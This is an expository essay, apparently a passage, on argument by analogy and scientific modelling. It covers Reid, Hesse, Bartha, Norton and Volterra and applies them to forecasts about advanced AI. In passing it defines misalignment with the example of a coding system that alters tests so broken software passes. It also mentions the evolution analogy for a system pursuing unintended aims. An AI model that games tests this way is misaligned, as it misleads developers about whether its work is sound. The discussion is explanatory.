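# Analogies and Models in Arguments About Advanced AI

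## What is an argument by analogy, and what is a scientific model?

An argument by analogy draws a conclusion about one thing from its similarity to another. People reason this way in medicine, law, history and the natural sciences, mostly when the thing they want to understand is new or can't be studied directly, but resembles something familiar. Advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, is such a case. Most of its effects on economies and governments have not happened yet, so people who try to predict them argue from past events whose outcomes they know.

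Four of these episodes recur. Evolution favoured human ancestors who left many offspring, yet their descendants use contraception, so an AI system trained towards one goal may pursue another. Economic growth sped up after the spread of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so AI may speed it up once more. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, so businesses will take decades to absorb AI. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections, so they could control dangerous AI by similar means.

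Opponents of such an argument usually reply by naming a difference between the two cases. The dispute then tends to stall, because any two things are alike in some ways and unlike in others. The important question is when an earlier case counts as evidence about AI at all. To answer it for a particular argument, one has to say which relation in the earlier case should hold again, what in AI corresponds to the things it related, and what observation would show that the match fails. Some of the arguments also include equations, and then it matters whether the equations amount to a scientific model of AI or add nothing to the comparison.

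### The form of the argument

The general form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets it out, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. S resembles T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So T has Q as well, or something similar to it, Q*.

S is the source, the familiar case one reasons from, and T is the target, the case one reasons about. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, so the argument is not a deductive proof, and its conclusion normally contains a word like "may" or "plausibly".

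Philosophers often illustrate argument by analogy with a passage from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid's *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). Reid compared the Earth with Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury. They all orbit the sun, though at different distances and in different periods, get their light from it, and obey the same law of gravitation. Several turn on an axis, and some have moons. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose from these similarities that various kinds of living creatures inhabit those planets too, and he claimed "some probability" for the conclusion.

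In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed writing such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The table below uses Mars as the target, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, and adds a difference of the kind Reid mentioned.

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | goes round the sun | goes round the sun |
| | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
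| | has a moon | has moons |
| | obeys the law of gravitation | obeys the law of gravitation |
| Known difference | orbit takes 365 days | orbit takes 687 days |
| Inferred similarity | supports life | may support life |

The row about moons goes slightly beyond the original, because nobody knew in 1785 that Mars had moons. The astronomer Asaph Hall discovered them in 1877.

The known similarities between source and target make up the positive analogy, and the known differences make up the negative analogy. Both terms go back to a 1921 book by John Maynard Keynes, as John Norton notes in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021). The neutral analogy consists of features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. For Reid, life on Mars was part of the neutral analogy. In *Analogy in the natural sciences*, Bartha (2015) takes from Hesse a smaller table, with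 one entry of each sort, about whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical (positive), the Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none (negative), and the Earth has humans but it is unknown whether the moon does (neutral).

Properties can move out of the neutral analogy as people learn more. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar to morphine in chemical structure, for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which pharmacologists had seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. Pain relief was then part of the neutral analogy. It moved into the positive analogy after tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that meperidine relieves pain.

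### Across the table and down it

Hesse's layout also distinguishes two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations run across the table and connect an entry for the source with the matching entry for the target. For example, the Earth turns on its axis, and so does Mars. Vertical relations run down a single column and connect features of the same case. In a passage that Norton quotes, Hesse wrote that vertical relations "will, in most cases, be causal", though they can also be statistical or logical.

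Reid's text contains a few vertical relations that the table leaves out. A planet that turns on its axis must have day and night, and a moon gives a planet light when the sun is absent. Each of these relations connects two features of the same planet. Reid did not connect day and night, or moonlight, with the existence of living things. The tests of a good analogy address how much such a gap weakens an argument. A long list of likenesses across the table is different from a reason why one feature should bring another with it.

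Reid was wary of arguments by analogy. He thought people are naturally inclined to see more similarity in things than there is. His example was the ancient anatomists, who seldom dissected human bodies and relied instead on four-footed animals whose insides they thought were close to ours. Later anatomists found many mistakes that came from this. Reid advised never relying on analogy where more direct evidence is available.

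The "may" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. It can express a degree of belief, meaning that the similarity raises the probability of life on Mars, perhaps only slightly. It can also mean only that the idea has passed a first screening and deserves investigation, with no probability attached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the probabilistic and modal conceptions of plausibility. The difference matters in practice because a person can accept that an idea deserves investigation without changing any forecast.

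### Models: water in a pipe, current in a wire

A scientific model is something that people study in place of a target in order to learn about the target. It can be a set of equations, a computer program or a physical object, such as a small replica of a bridge. (AI developers use the same word for a trained network. A language model in their sense is usually the thing under study, and stands in for nothing else.)

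People often think about electricity by comparing current in a wire to water flowing through a pipe, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Nave's *DC Circuit Water Analogy* compares a battery to a pump. The battery takes in charge at low voltage and ejects it at high voltage, just as the pump takes in water at low pressure and ejects it at high pressure, so voltage corresponds to pressure. Current, which is the charge that passes each second, corresponds to the volume of water that passes each second.

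Ohm's law gives the current in the wire:

I = (V₂ − V₁) / R

Here I is the current, V₂ − V₁ is the difference in voltage between the two ends of the wire, and R is the wire's electrical resistance. Poiseuille's law gives the flow of water in the pipe, in the notation of UCF's *Viscosity and Laminar Flow; Poiseuille's Law*, a chapter of an introductory physics textbook:

Q = (P₂ − P₁) / R

Q is the volume of water flowing per second, P₂ − P₁ is the difference in pressure between the ends of the pipe, and R is now the pipe's resistance to flow. For a given pipe and liquid, R is constant only while the flow is smooth, with the water moving in layers that do not mix. Eddies raise the resistance greatly.

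Replacing Q with I and P with V, and changing the meaning of R, turns the second equation into the first. A one-to-one matching of this kind, which pairs the parts of two systems and preserves the relations among them, is an isomorphism. It lets a person work out a result in one system and apply it to the other. For example, two identical pipes connected side by side across the same pressure difference each carry (P₂ − P₁) / R, so together they carry twice the flow of one pipe, as would a single pipe with half the resistance. From this, a student can predict that two identical wires side by side will carry twice the current of one. Engineers have used a similar match between equations to predict the stresses in a planned structure from measurements of water flowing through pipes.

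The match has a boundary, and the equations show where it lies. For a pipe of length ℓ and radius r, the resistance is

R = 8ηℓ / (πr⁴)

where η is the viscosity of the liquid, its internal friction. For a wire of the same dimensions it is

R = ρℓ / (πr²)

where ρ is a constant that depends on the metal. Length enters both formulas in the same way: a pipe or wire twice as long has twice the resistance. The radius does not. Doubling it divides the resistance of the pipe by sixteen and that of the wire by four. So if the student replaces the two wires with one thicker wire of the same total cross-section, the current stays as it was. The same replacement with pipes doubles the flow. Anyone who carried the pipe's result over to the wire would be wrong by a factor of two.

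In Hesse's terms, the effect of the radius is part of the negative analogy between pipe and wire. The negative analogy also includes the energy of the magnetic field around a current, which the water comparison leaves out. In *What's Wrong with the Water circuit analogy?*, Nave reports that one college teacher warns against using the comparison for motors and generators for this reason. Nave still finds it useful for simple circuits.

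Unlike Reid's planets, water and electric charge have very little in common as substances. But the pipe and the wire share a vertical relation, because within each of them the flow equals the difference that drives it divided by the resistance. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of shared structure is enough to make one system a model of another.

### Four terms from AI and biology

Arguments about AI also use technical terms, including some that describe how developers train a neural network. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by a long chain of arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them or more. In the simplest case, developers give the network examples for which they have the right answer, such as passages of text with the next word hidden, and a formula measures how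 far the network's output is from that answer. The training program uses calculus to find which small change to each parameter would reduce this error, then moves all the parameters a little in that direction. In symbols, it replaces θ with θ − α∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and α for the size of the step. Repeating this step on fresh examples is called gradient descent.

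Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts instead of showing it the right answer. A person, a program or another network gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training changes the parameters so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. In large language models, gradient steps usually make these changes too. For example, a coding system might attempt a task sixteen times and get a reward of 1 for each program that passes a set of tests and 0 for the rest. After the update, it writes programs like the successful ones more often.

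Natural selection works on populations. Individuals differ, they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. Types that leave more offspring become more common. A type's fitness is the relative number of offspring or copies it leaves. Small differences in fitness add up quickly. A type that starts as 1% of a population and leaves 10% more offspring than the others each generation makes up more than half of the population within fifty generations. Charles Darwin supported the idea of natural selection partly by analogy, with the breeding of domestic animals and plants as the source. In an 1860 letter, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judged that this analogy and some general facts about living things made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that was reason enough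 to test whether it explained the facts.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A coding system that tries to write working software and fails lacks skill, but one that alters the tests so that broken software passes is misaligned if its developers wanted software that works. In the argument from human evolution, natural selection in the source column corresponds to gradient descent and reinforcement learning in the target column, and fitness corresponds to the error or the reward. Misalignment is the last entry in the target column because it is the argument's conclusion, as life on other planets was in Reid's argument.

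## What makes an argument by analogy strong or weak?

Reid listed several ways the other planets resemble the Earth. Most readers feel that the list counts for something, but not much. The oldest test of an argument by analogy replaces this feeling with a calculation.

### Counting similarities

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill judged an analogy by weighing the known points of agreement against the known points of difference. If two things agree in nine of the ten properties compared, then on Mill's account the probability that they agree in a further one is 0.9, just as a person who draws ten balls from an urn and finds nine white ones expects most of the rest to be white. Mill added that people must already know a good deal about both things. A botanist can guess the properties of a newly discovered plant in this way, but Mill rejected Reid's argument for life on Saturn because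 astronomers knew so few of the planet's properties.

The ratio depends on which features are counted. The table for Earth and Mars had four known similarities and one known difference, so similarities made up 0.8 of the known features. If we add that Mars is smaller, colder and farther from the sun, with thinner air, there are five differences and the figure falls to 0.44. The urn comparison also assumes that the balls are drawn at random. Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry on analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that in an argument people choose which features to list. An advocate lists similarities and a critic lists differences.

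Some similarities give an argument by analogy no support. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed this in 1964 by comparing swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, behaves logically like "is congruent with" (has the same length as), applied to line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan has the same colour as another, the second has the same colour as the first. If the second also has the same colour as a third, then so does the first. Congruence follows all the same rules. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but the similarity gives no reason to conclude that segments of the same length do.

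In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), the computer scientists Davies and Russell argue that similarity alone doesn't make an analogy strong. If someone examines a red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak and its beak is scratched, the next red robin probably also has legs longer than its beak, but it probably doesn't have a scratch. The two birds are equally similar in both inferences, so the difference in strength must come from how being a robin is connected to each property.

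### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse built such a connection into her test. She proposed that an acceptable argument by analogy must meet three conditions:

- **Material analogy.** The source and the target share observable properties, which people could notice without a theory of either. People noticed that echoes resemble reflections long before they had detailed theories of sound and light.
- **Causal condition.** In the source, a causal relation links the shared properties to the property that the argument carries over, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target.
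- **No essential difference.** Nobody has shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the source.

Bartha considers these conditions a fair approximation of how people ordinarily judge analogies. They rule out the swan argument, since being the same colour does not cause swans to flock. But each condition also excludes some good arguments.

Requiring material analogy would rule out analogies in mathematics, where nothing is observable in Hesse's sense. It also counts against some successful analogies in physics, such as Norton's example in *The Material Theory of Induction* of gravity and static electricity, whose fields obey the same mathematical law apart from a difference of sign.

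Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning is the standard counterexample to the causal condition. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" that experimenters produced in laboratories. For example, both give light of the same colour, move swiftly along a crooked path, pass through metals and can melt them, make a cracking noise, kill animals, start fires and smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracts the laboratory fluid, so Franklin thought it would probably attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, only that they went together in the laboratory, but this strong correlation was enough to make the idea reasonable. In May 1752 French experimenters drew sparks from a tall pointed iron rod during a storm.

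A causal link does not guarantee a true conclusion either. Norton points out that living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but inferring from fish that whales have gills would be a mistake.

Hesse's example of an essential difference comes from the theory of heat. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. In the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others showed that heat can turn into work, so heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so Hesse concluded that the analogy had become unacceptable. Bartha replies that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The analogy between water pipes and electric wires supports his view. Radius affects water flow and electric current differently, which invalidates an inference from a wide pipe to a thick wire, but not one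 from a pair of identical pipes to a pair of identical wires.

### Matching systems of relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner took a different approach in 1983. In her structure-mapping theory, an analogy matches relations, and the things related need not resemble each other. Some relations connect other relations. In the pipe, for instance, the pressure is higher at one end than at the other, which causes water to flow between them. "Higher than" and "flows to" relate parts of the pipe, while "causes" relates those two facts. According to Gentner's systematicity principle, a feature is more likely to carry over to the target if it belongs to a connected system of matching relations than if it stands alone. Gentner and her colleagues wrote a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, that searches for the best match between descriptions of two cases. In its original form, it scored matches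 by structure alone, regardless of what the relations were.

The principle works better as a description of how people compare things than as a test of whether an argument is good. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) cites experiments in which people preferred to map relations joined by a cause or a mathematical rule over a collection of unconnected relations.

In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay suggested that simple life might exist on Mars, since microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, but about 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer, so ancient Mars matches Antarctica less closely. By the systematicity principle, the Antarctic lakes should therefore support life on present-day Mars more strongly than life on ancient Mars. But cold hinders life, so the analogy should support life on ancient Mars more strongly. Under the principle,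 every match that fits into the structure strengthens the analogy, whether the matching factor helps to produce the outcome or prevent it.

Gentner says that after finding the best match, people should also check that an inference is consistent with the match, that it contradicts nothing they know about the target and, if they have a goal, that it is relevant to that goal. These checks remove some bad inferences, but they don't settle the Mars case. Both conclusions are consistent with what people know about Mars, so someone still has to notice that cold makes life less likely.

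### Bartha's articulation model

In Bartha's own test, which he calls the articulation model, one states what produced the result in the source before comparing the source with anything. A good argument then has to meet two requirements. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source between the features it shares with the target and the feature that the argument carries over. The connection may be a cause, a correlation, an explanation, a function or a mathematical proof, and the features essential to it are the *critical factors*. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

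To apply the model, one checks whether each critical factor has a counterpart in the target. At least one must be known to have a counterpart. If any is known to lack one, that difference is a critical disanalogy and defeats the argument. Other similarities and differences do not matter, however many there are.

In British negligence law, for example, the House of Lords in 1932 held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer had a duty of reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably cause harm and because the consumer had no chance to examine the product first. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repairs caused a lift to collapse. Lifts and ginger beer have almost nothing in common, but the lift case had both critical factors. The principle did not cover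 a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) uses rectangles and boxes as a case where the connection is exact. Among all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. With a perimeter of 40 cm, a 15 × 5 rectangle has an area of 75 cm², a 12 × 8 rectangle has 96 cm² and a 10 × 10 square has 100 cm². By analogy, one might guess that among boxes with the same total edge length, the cube has the largest volume.

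The prior association is the proof for rectangles. Call the sides x and y. The perimeter is constant, so x + y = c for some constant c, and the area is

A = xy = x(c − x)

The slope of A with respect to x is c − 2x. It is positive when x is less than c/2 and negative when x is greater, so the area is largest at x = c/2. Then y is c/2 as well, and the rectangle is a square.

The critical factors are everything this proof relies on: the formulas for area and perimeter, the constant perimeter, and the use of the slope to find a maximum. Boxes have a counterpart for each. The volume of a box is xyz, again a product of the sides. The total length of its edges is 4(x + y + z), which can also be held constant. The volume then depends on only two variables, and calculus has a method for finding the maximum of such a function. Since there is no critical disanalogy, a mathematician can see that the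 guess about cubes is plausible before proving it.

The guess is also true. If x + y + z = c, the volume is V = xy(c − x − y). Its slope with respect to x is y(c − 2x − y), and its slope with respect to y is x(c − x − 2y). For a box with positive sides, both slopes are zero only when x = y = c/3, which makes z = c/3 too.

Even here, we have to choose which features correspond. The encyclopedia entry fixes the surface area of the box instead of the total length of its edges. The cube still has the largest volume, but the match with the proof is looser, because a perimeter is a sum of lengths and a surface area is a sum of products. People who argue by analogy about AI have to make the same kind of choice with far less to guide them, for example when they decide what in AI training corresponds to fitness.

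In Bartha's model, a critical factor does not count against an argument if nobody has checked whether the target has it. An argument about a poorly understood target therefore passes more easily than one about a familiar target, whereas Mill trusted analogies least where people knew least. This matters less because Bartha takes a passing argument to show only that its conclusion is worth investigating. He also acknowledges in the encyclopedia that the model may be too vague or too permissive.

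### Norton's local facts

Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for a general test of analogies. The astronomers who took lines on Mars for canals used the same form of argument as people whose analogies succeeded, and so did the physicists who inferred that light must travel through a medium because other kinds of wave do. He argues that however many conditions philosophers add to the form, part of the judgement will always be left to intuition. In his view, an analogy is justified by a particular fact that applies to both the source and the target. He calls this the *fact of analogy*, and thinks anyone who doubts the inference should investigate it.

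Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon in 1610. Through a telescope, he saw bright points in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then joined the bright part, just as mountain peaks on Earth catch the morning sun before the plains do. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows in both places. Once we accept this fact, we no longer need the comparison with Earth. Norton observes that Galileo could equally have thought of a person's head turning in a room lit by a lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose first.

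Galileo could even calculate a peak's height. Some sunlit peaks were more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter from the edge of the sunlight, and a twentieth is 100 miles if the diameter is 2,000. A ray that grazes the moon at the edge of the sunlight and continues to the peak forms a right triangle with the moon's centre. The distance from the centre to the peak is then √(1,000² + 100²), or about 1,005 miles. Subtracting the radius of 1,000 miles puts the peak almost five miles above the surface, which Galileo rounded down to four.

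Engineers treat analogies in the same factual way. When hot gas flows through a cooler tube, friction with the wall slows it and the wall also draws heat from it. The Reynolds analogy, named after the engineer Osborne Reynolds, is the claim that these two losses are proportional:

f / 8 = St

Here f is the friction factor, which measures the loss of momentum, and St is the Stanton number, which measures the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because engineers can work out f fairly easily from pressure differences, while heat transfer is much harder to measure. They test the analogy by measuring both sides of the equation, not by listing similarities between heat and momentum. It holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

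Bartha agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy, and says he never meant the articulation model to be one. He objects that Norton's account works only if people can state the fact of analogy and have some evidence for it apart from the analogy itself. Galileo could do both, because he understood how sunlight casts shadows. But a mathematician reasoning from rectangles to boxes can't, because the fact that covers both shapes would be a general theorem, and anyone who already had that theorem wouldn't need the analogy.

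Bartha's other example is an analogy that failed. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, just as a tuning fork or a vibrating string produces sound only at certain frequencies. In the nineteenth century George Stokes and George Johnstone Stoney suggested that the two phenomena were alike, and expected the frequencies of the light to be in whole-number ratios. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, which was the idea they wanted to test, and it turned out to be wrong. Bartha thinks it was still reasonable to test it, whereas on Norton's account their inference was unjustified.

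Much of this disagreement arises because the arguments have different purposes. Stokes and Stoney wanted to know what to investigate, and an analogy with no critical disanalogy was enough for that. Galileo wanted the height of lunar mountains in miles, so he needed a fact about light that held on both the Earth and the Moon. Someone who estimates a date or growth rate for AI from an earlier case should likewise be able to state a fact that holds in both cases.

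### Determination rules

Davies and Russell asked what a person would have to know for an argument by analogy to be deductively valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Suppose Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang GLX V6 hatchback in good condition. If Bob's car is worth $3,500, John's is probably worth about $3,500 too. But if Bob's car is red, nothing follows about the colour of John's. Both arguments have the same form, so the good one must depend on an unstated premise.

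"All cars of this kind are worth $3,500" would make the argument valid. It would also make Bob's car irrelevant, because John could work out the value of his own car without it. Davies and Russell wanted a premise that justifies the inference but still leaves the source something to contribute. Their solution was the determination rule, which states that certain features fix a value without stating what the value is:

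for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

In the example, F stands for the car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year, and G stands for its value. The two cars agree in F, so they must agree in G. Bob's car is worth $3,500, so John's is too. The rule does not give a price without the value of Bob's car. It also does not support a conclusion about colour, because the features in F do not determine colour.

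In a simpler version for yes-or-no properties, either everything with property P also has Q, or nothing with P does. Observing one thing with P then shows which is true.

With such a rule, a computer program can ignore irrelevant similarities. In one of Davies and Russell's examples, the program has to find the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. It can compare him with Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height who speaks Italian, or with Jill, a British woman two inches shorter who speaks English. Because the program has a rule that nationality determines native language, except for the Swiss, it compares Jack with Jill and answers "English", even though Jack has more in common with Giuseppe.

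The inference is reliable only if the rule is true. A British person whose first language is Welsh would be a counterexample to the rule that nationality determines first language. For used cars, the encyclopedia entry lists year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, which differs from Davies and Russell's list. A rule can include unnecessary features and still hold, but it fails if it omits one that matters. Davies and Russell's list omits mileage, so if mileage affects the price of a car in good condition, two Mustangs that match on their list could have different values.

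The determination rule makes the argument valid, but the rule itself must then be justified, and Bartha argues that this is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Schaumann had no list of the features that determine whether a compound relieves pain, and people test drugs on animals partly because nobody has a complete list of what determines a drug's effects. Davies and Russell acknowledged that they had not worked out how to acquire such rules, though one of their suggestions was to infer them from many observed cases. Davies (1988) later defined a statistical counterpart of determination, called "uniformity", in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance*.

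Determination rules still help identify what an argument assumes. If someone argues from human evolution to AI, one can ask which features of a training process are supposed to determine the resulting system's aims.

### Worth testing is not the same as confirmed

The difference between a hypothesis that deserves investigation and one that has become more probable is sharpest in Bayesian terms, where a person's confidence in a claim is a probability. Evidence E confirms hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if

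Pr(H | E and K) > Pr(H | K)

In words, the hypothesis must be more probable with the evidence than without it.

Let H be the claim that an AI system trained towards one goal will pursue another. Let E be the fact that evolution favoured ancestors with many offspring and that their descendants use contraception. People who argue about AI have known E for years, so it is already part of their background knowledge, K. The probability of H given both E and K is therefore the same as its probability given K alone, and E does not confirm H. The encyclopedia entry describes two further obstacles. It is hard to express everything in an analogy as a single proposition E, and a completely new hypothesis may have no earlier probability to raise.

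Bayesians also cannot adopt a rule of raising a hypothesis's probability whenever they find a good analogy for it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence will accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

One reply is that analogies help to set the starting probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought they were among the most important ways to show that a hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously. The starting probability can matter a great deal. Suppose an observation is twenty times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. A person who began at 1 in 10,000 will end up at about 0.2%, and one who began at 1 in 20 will end up at about 51%. The observation confirms the hypothesis in both cases, but an analogy may explain why the second person began so much higher. This reply applies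 only to new hypotheses.

More liberal Bayesians allow people to revise their starting probabilities later, without new evidence or a rule to follow. Archaeologists do something similar when a comparison with a living community changes how they interpret old finds. Van Fraassen's objection does not apply to such revisions, because they follow no rule that anyone could exploit. But without a rule, nothing determines how far an analogy should move anyone's opinion. Two people can accept the same comparison between evolution and AI training, change their forecasts by very different amounts, and have no way to settle which is right.

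A third group of philosophers argues that experiments on a stand-in can confirm claims about a target nobody can reach, such as a black hole. Those experiments at least produce new evidence.

### How well people predict from past cases

People forecast from past cases, but they tend to remember the wrong ones. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue for a point by making an analogy. The situation they discussed had the same structure as the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts in a field are better at recalling cases that share only the structure.

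In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (2007) designed and tested a procedure to make experts use analogies more carefully. Experts listed past cases similar to a conflict, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome with one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derived the forecast from these answers. In tests on decisions that people had made in eight conflicts, experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts who worked together were no more accurate than those who worked alone.

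The samples in this research were small. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green 2021), the thesis behind it, reports 60 forecasts by experts who worked alone with structured analogies and 96 by experts who used unaided judgement. If the forecasts were independent, samples of that size would show a gap of 14 percentage points about 8% of the time even if the two methods were equally accurate. The 60% figure needs extra caution because experts were not randomly assigned to that group. Those who could recall two good cases may have known more about that kind of conflict. Green also found that having students act out the roles of the people in the conflict worked better than either method.

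In a related study of unaided judgement, the experts' confidence did not indicate their accuracy. Their 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate, while their 35 low-confidence forecasts were 41% accurate, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

### Choosing the class

Reference-class forecasting uses a whole class of similar past cases instead of the few closest ones. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s. A forecaster picks the class, finds how its outcomes were distributed, and uses that distribution as the starting point for the new case before considering the new case's details.

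Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure for the British Department for Transport in 2004. Planners tend to underestimate costs, so the guidance gave percentages to add to their estimates, based on how far past projects had overrun. For a rail project, planners who would accept a 50% risk of going over budget had to add 40%, and those who would accept only a 20% risk had to add 57%.

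Political forecasting also provides some evidence. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved participants' accuracy scores by 6 to 11% over those of untrained participants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The training taught people to look for comparison classes, among other techniques. The study tested these techniques together, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

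The method doesn't specify which class to use. Every case belongs to many classes, and the outcomes in those classes can differ widely. John Venn discussed this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and philosophers now call it the reference-class problem. Flyvbjerg's guidance, for example, grouped guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with rail. At a 50% risk of overrun, two fairly similar £100 million bus schemes would therefore get budgets of £115 million for the one on wheels and £140 million for the one on tracks. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the new case but leaves fewer of them to learn from.

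For AI, the reference classes are small and their forecasts differ widely. Grouping AI with the electric motor suggests that its effects will take decades to arrive, while grouping it with farming and the Industrial Revolution suggests that it could transform the economy much faster, though that class has only two members. A determination rule would settle which class to use, because it would list the features the cases must share. Without one, a forecaster can at least try several classes and report how much the forecast changes.

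## How does reasoning with a model differ from reasoning by analogy?

A forecaster can write down equations for the case at hand and work out what follows from them, instead of looking for the right past case. The mathematician Vito Volterra did this in the 1920s to explain a change in the fish population of the Adriatic Sea. Fishing there almost stopped during the First World War, and the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona later found that predatory fish made up a larger share of the population than before. It was not obvious why a break from fishing should favour predators. The philosophers Levy and Currie use Volterra's solution as their example of a theoretical model in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*.

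Volterra imagined a sea with one kind of prey and one kind of predator, which meet at random. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, the equations are

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Without predators, prey multiply at the rate r. Predators catch prey at the rate aVP, each catch adds b new predators on average, and predators die at the rate m.

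Both populations rise and fall in cycles. Dividing the first equation by V gives the proportional growth rate of the prey, r − aP. The prey end each cycle at the number they started from, so this rate must average zero over the cycle, and the average number of predators, P, must be r/a. By the same reasoning, V averages m/(ab).

Fishing that removes both kinds at a rate f lowers r to r − f and raises m to m + f. Suppose r is 0.6 per year, m is 0.4 and f is 0.2. While the fishing lasts, predators average 0.4/a and prey 0.6/(ab). When it stops, predators average 0.6/a and prey 0.4/(ab). Predators have increased by half and prey have fallen by a third, which is the direction of the change that D'Ancona found. (Levy and Currie's own summary has the effect of fishing backwards, but the passage they quote from Volterra agrees with the equations.)

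The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Michael Weisberg describe modelling in general as indirect study of this kind. The modeller first builds and analyses a simplified stand-in, then asks whether it is enough like the target for the results to apply. Volterra's averages are correct for the imaginary sea whatever happens in the Adriatic. The comparison with real fish came afterwards, and Volterra knew what to compare because he had chosen every feature of the imaginary sea. The result depends on the prey population growing more slowly when predators are common, and on the predator population growing faster when prey are common.

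Levy and Currie call this final comparison a kind of analogical reasoning, but the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones distinguished models from analogies in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that people judge an analogy by how similar the source is to the target, and a model by how well it makes sense of data about the target. Many models start from an analogy, but in her view modellers are not aiming for likeness.

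### Dropping the source

The term aVP has the same form as the rate of a simple reaction between two well-mixed gases, which is proportional to the product of their concentrations. Alfred Lotka, who arrived at Volterra's equations independently, had earlier written similar ones for chemical reactions. But to find out whether the term is right for fish, a biologist would count how many prey a predator catches when prey are scarce and when they are plentiful. If doubling the prey doesn't double the catch, perhaps because predators get full, the term is wrong, regardless of how closely fish resemble molecules. If the term is right, the biologist can measure a without using any chemistry.

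An argument by analogy does not allow this. Without the Earth, Reid's argument gives no reason to expect life on Saturn.

Computing methods that programmers take from other sciences can keep much or little of their source. Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones (2002) compare three such methods in *Modelling data*. One of them, artificial neural networks, began as simple models of the brain. Bailer-Jones and Bailer-Jones think that people who use these networks to analyse data would now probably find it easier to learn about them directly than by comparing them to the brain. They also warn that the name may mislead people into thinking the networks are like brains.

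Simulated annealing keeps much more of its source. In annealing, a worker heats a material and cools it slowly, so that its particles settle into an arrangement with low energy. The computer program searches in a similar way for the settings that give the lowest error. It tries small random changes and accepts any that reduce the error. If a change would raise the error from E₁ to E₂, the program accepts it with probability

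p = exp(−(E₂ − E₁) / kT)

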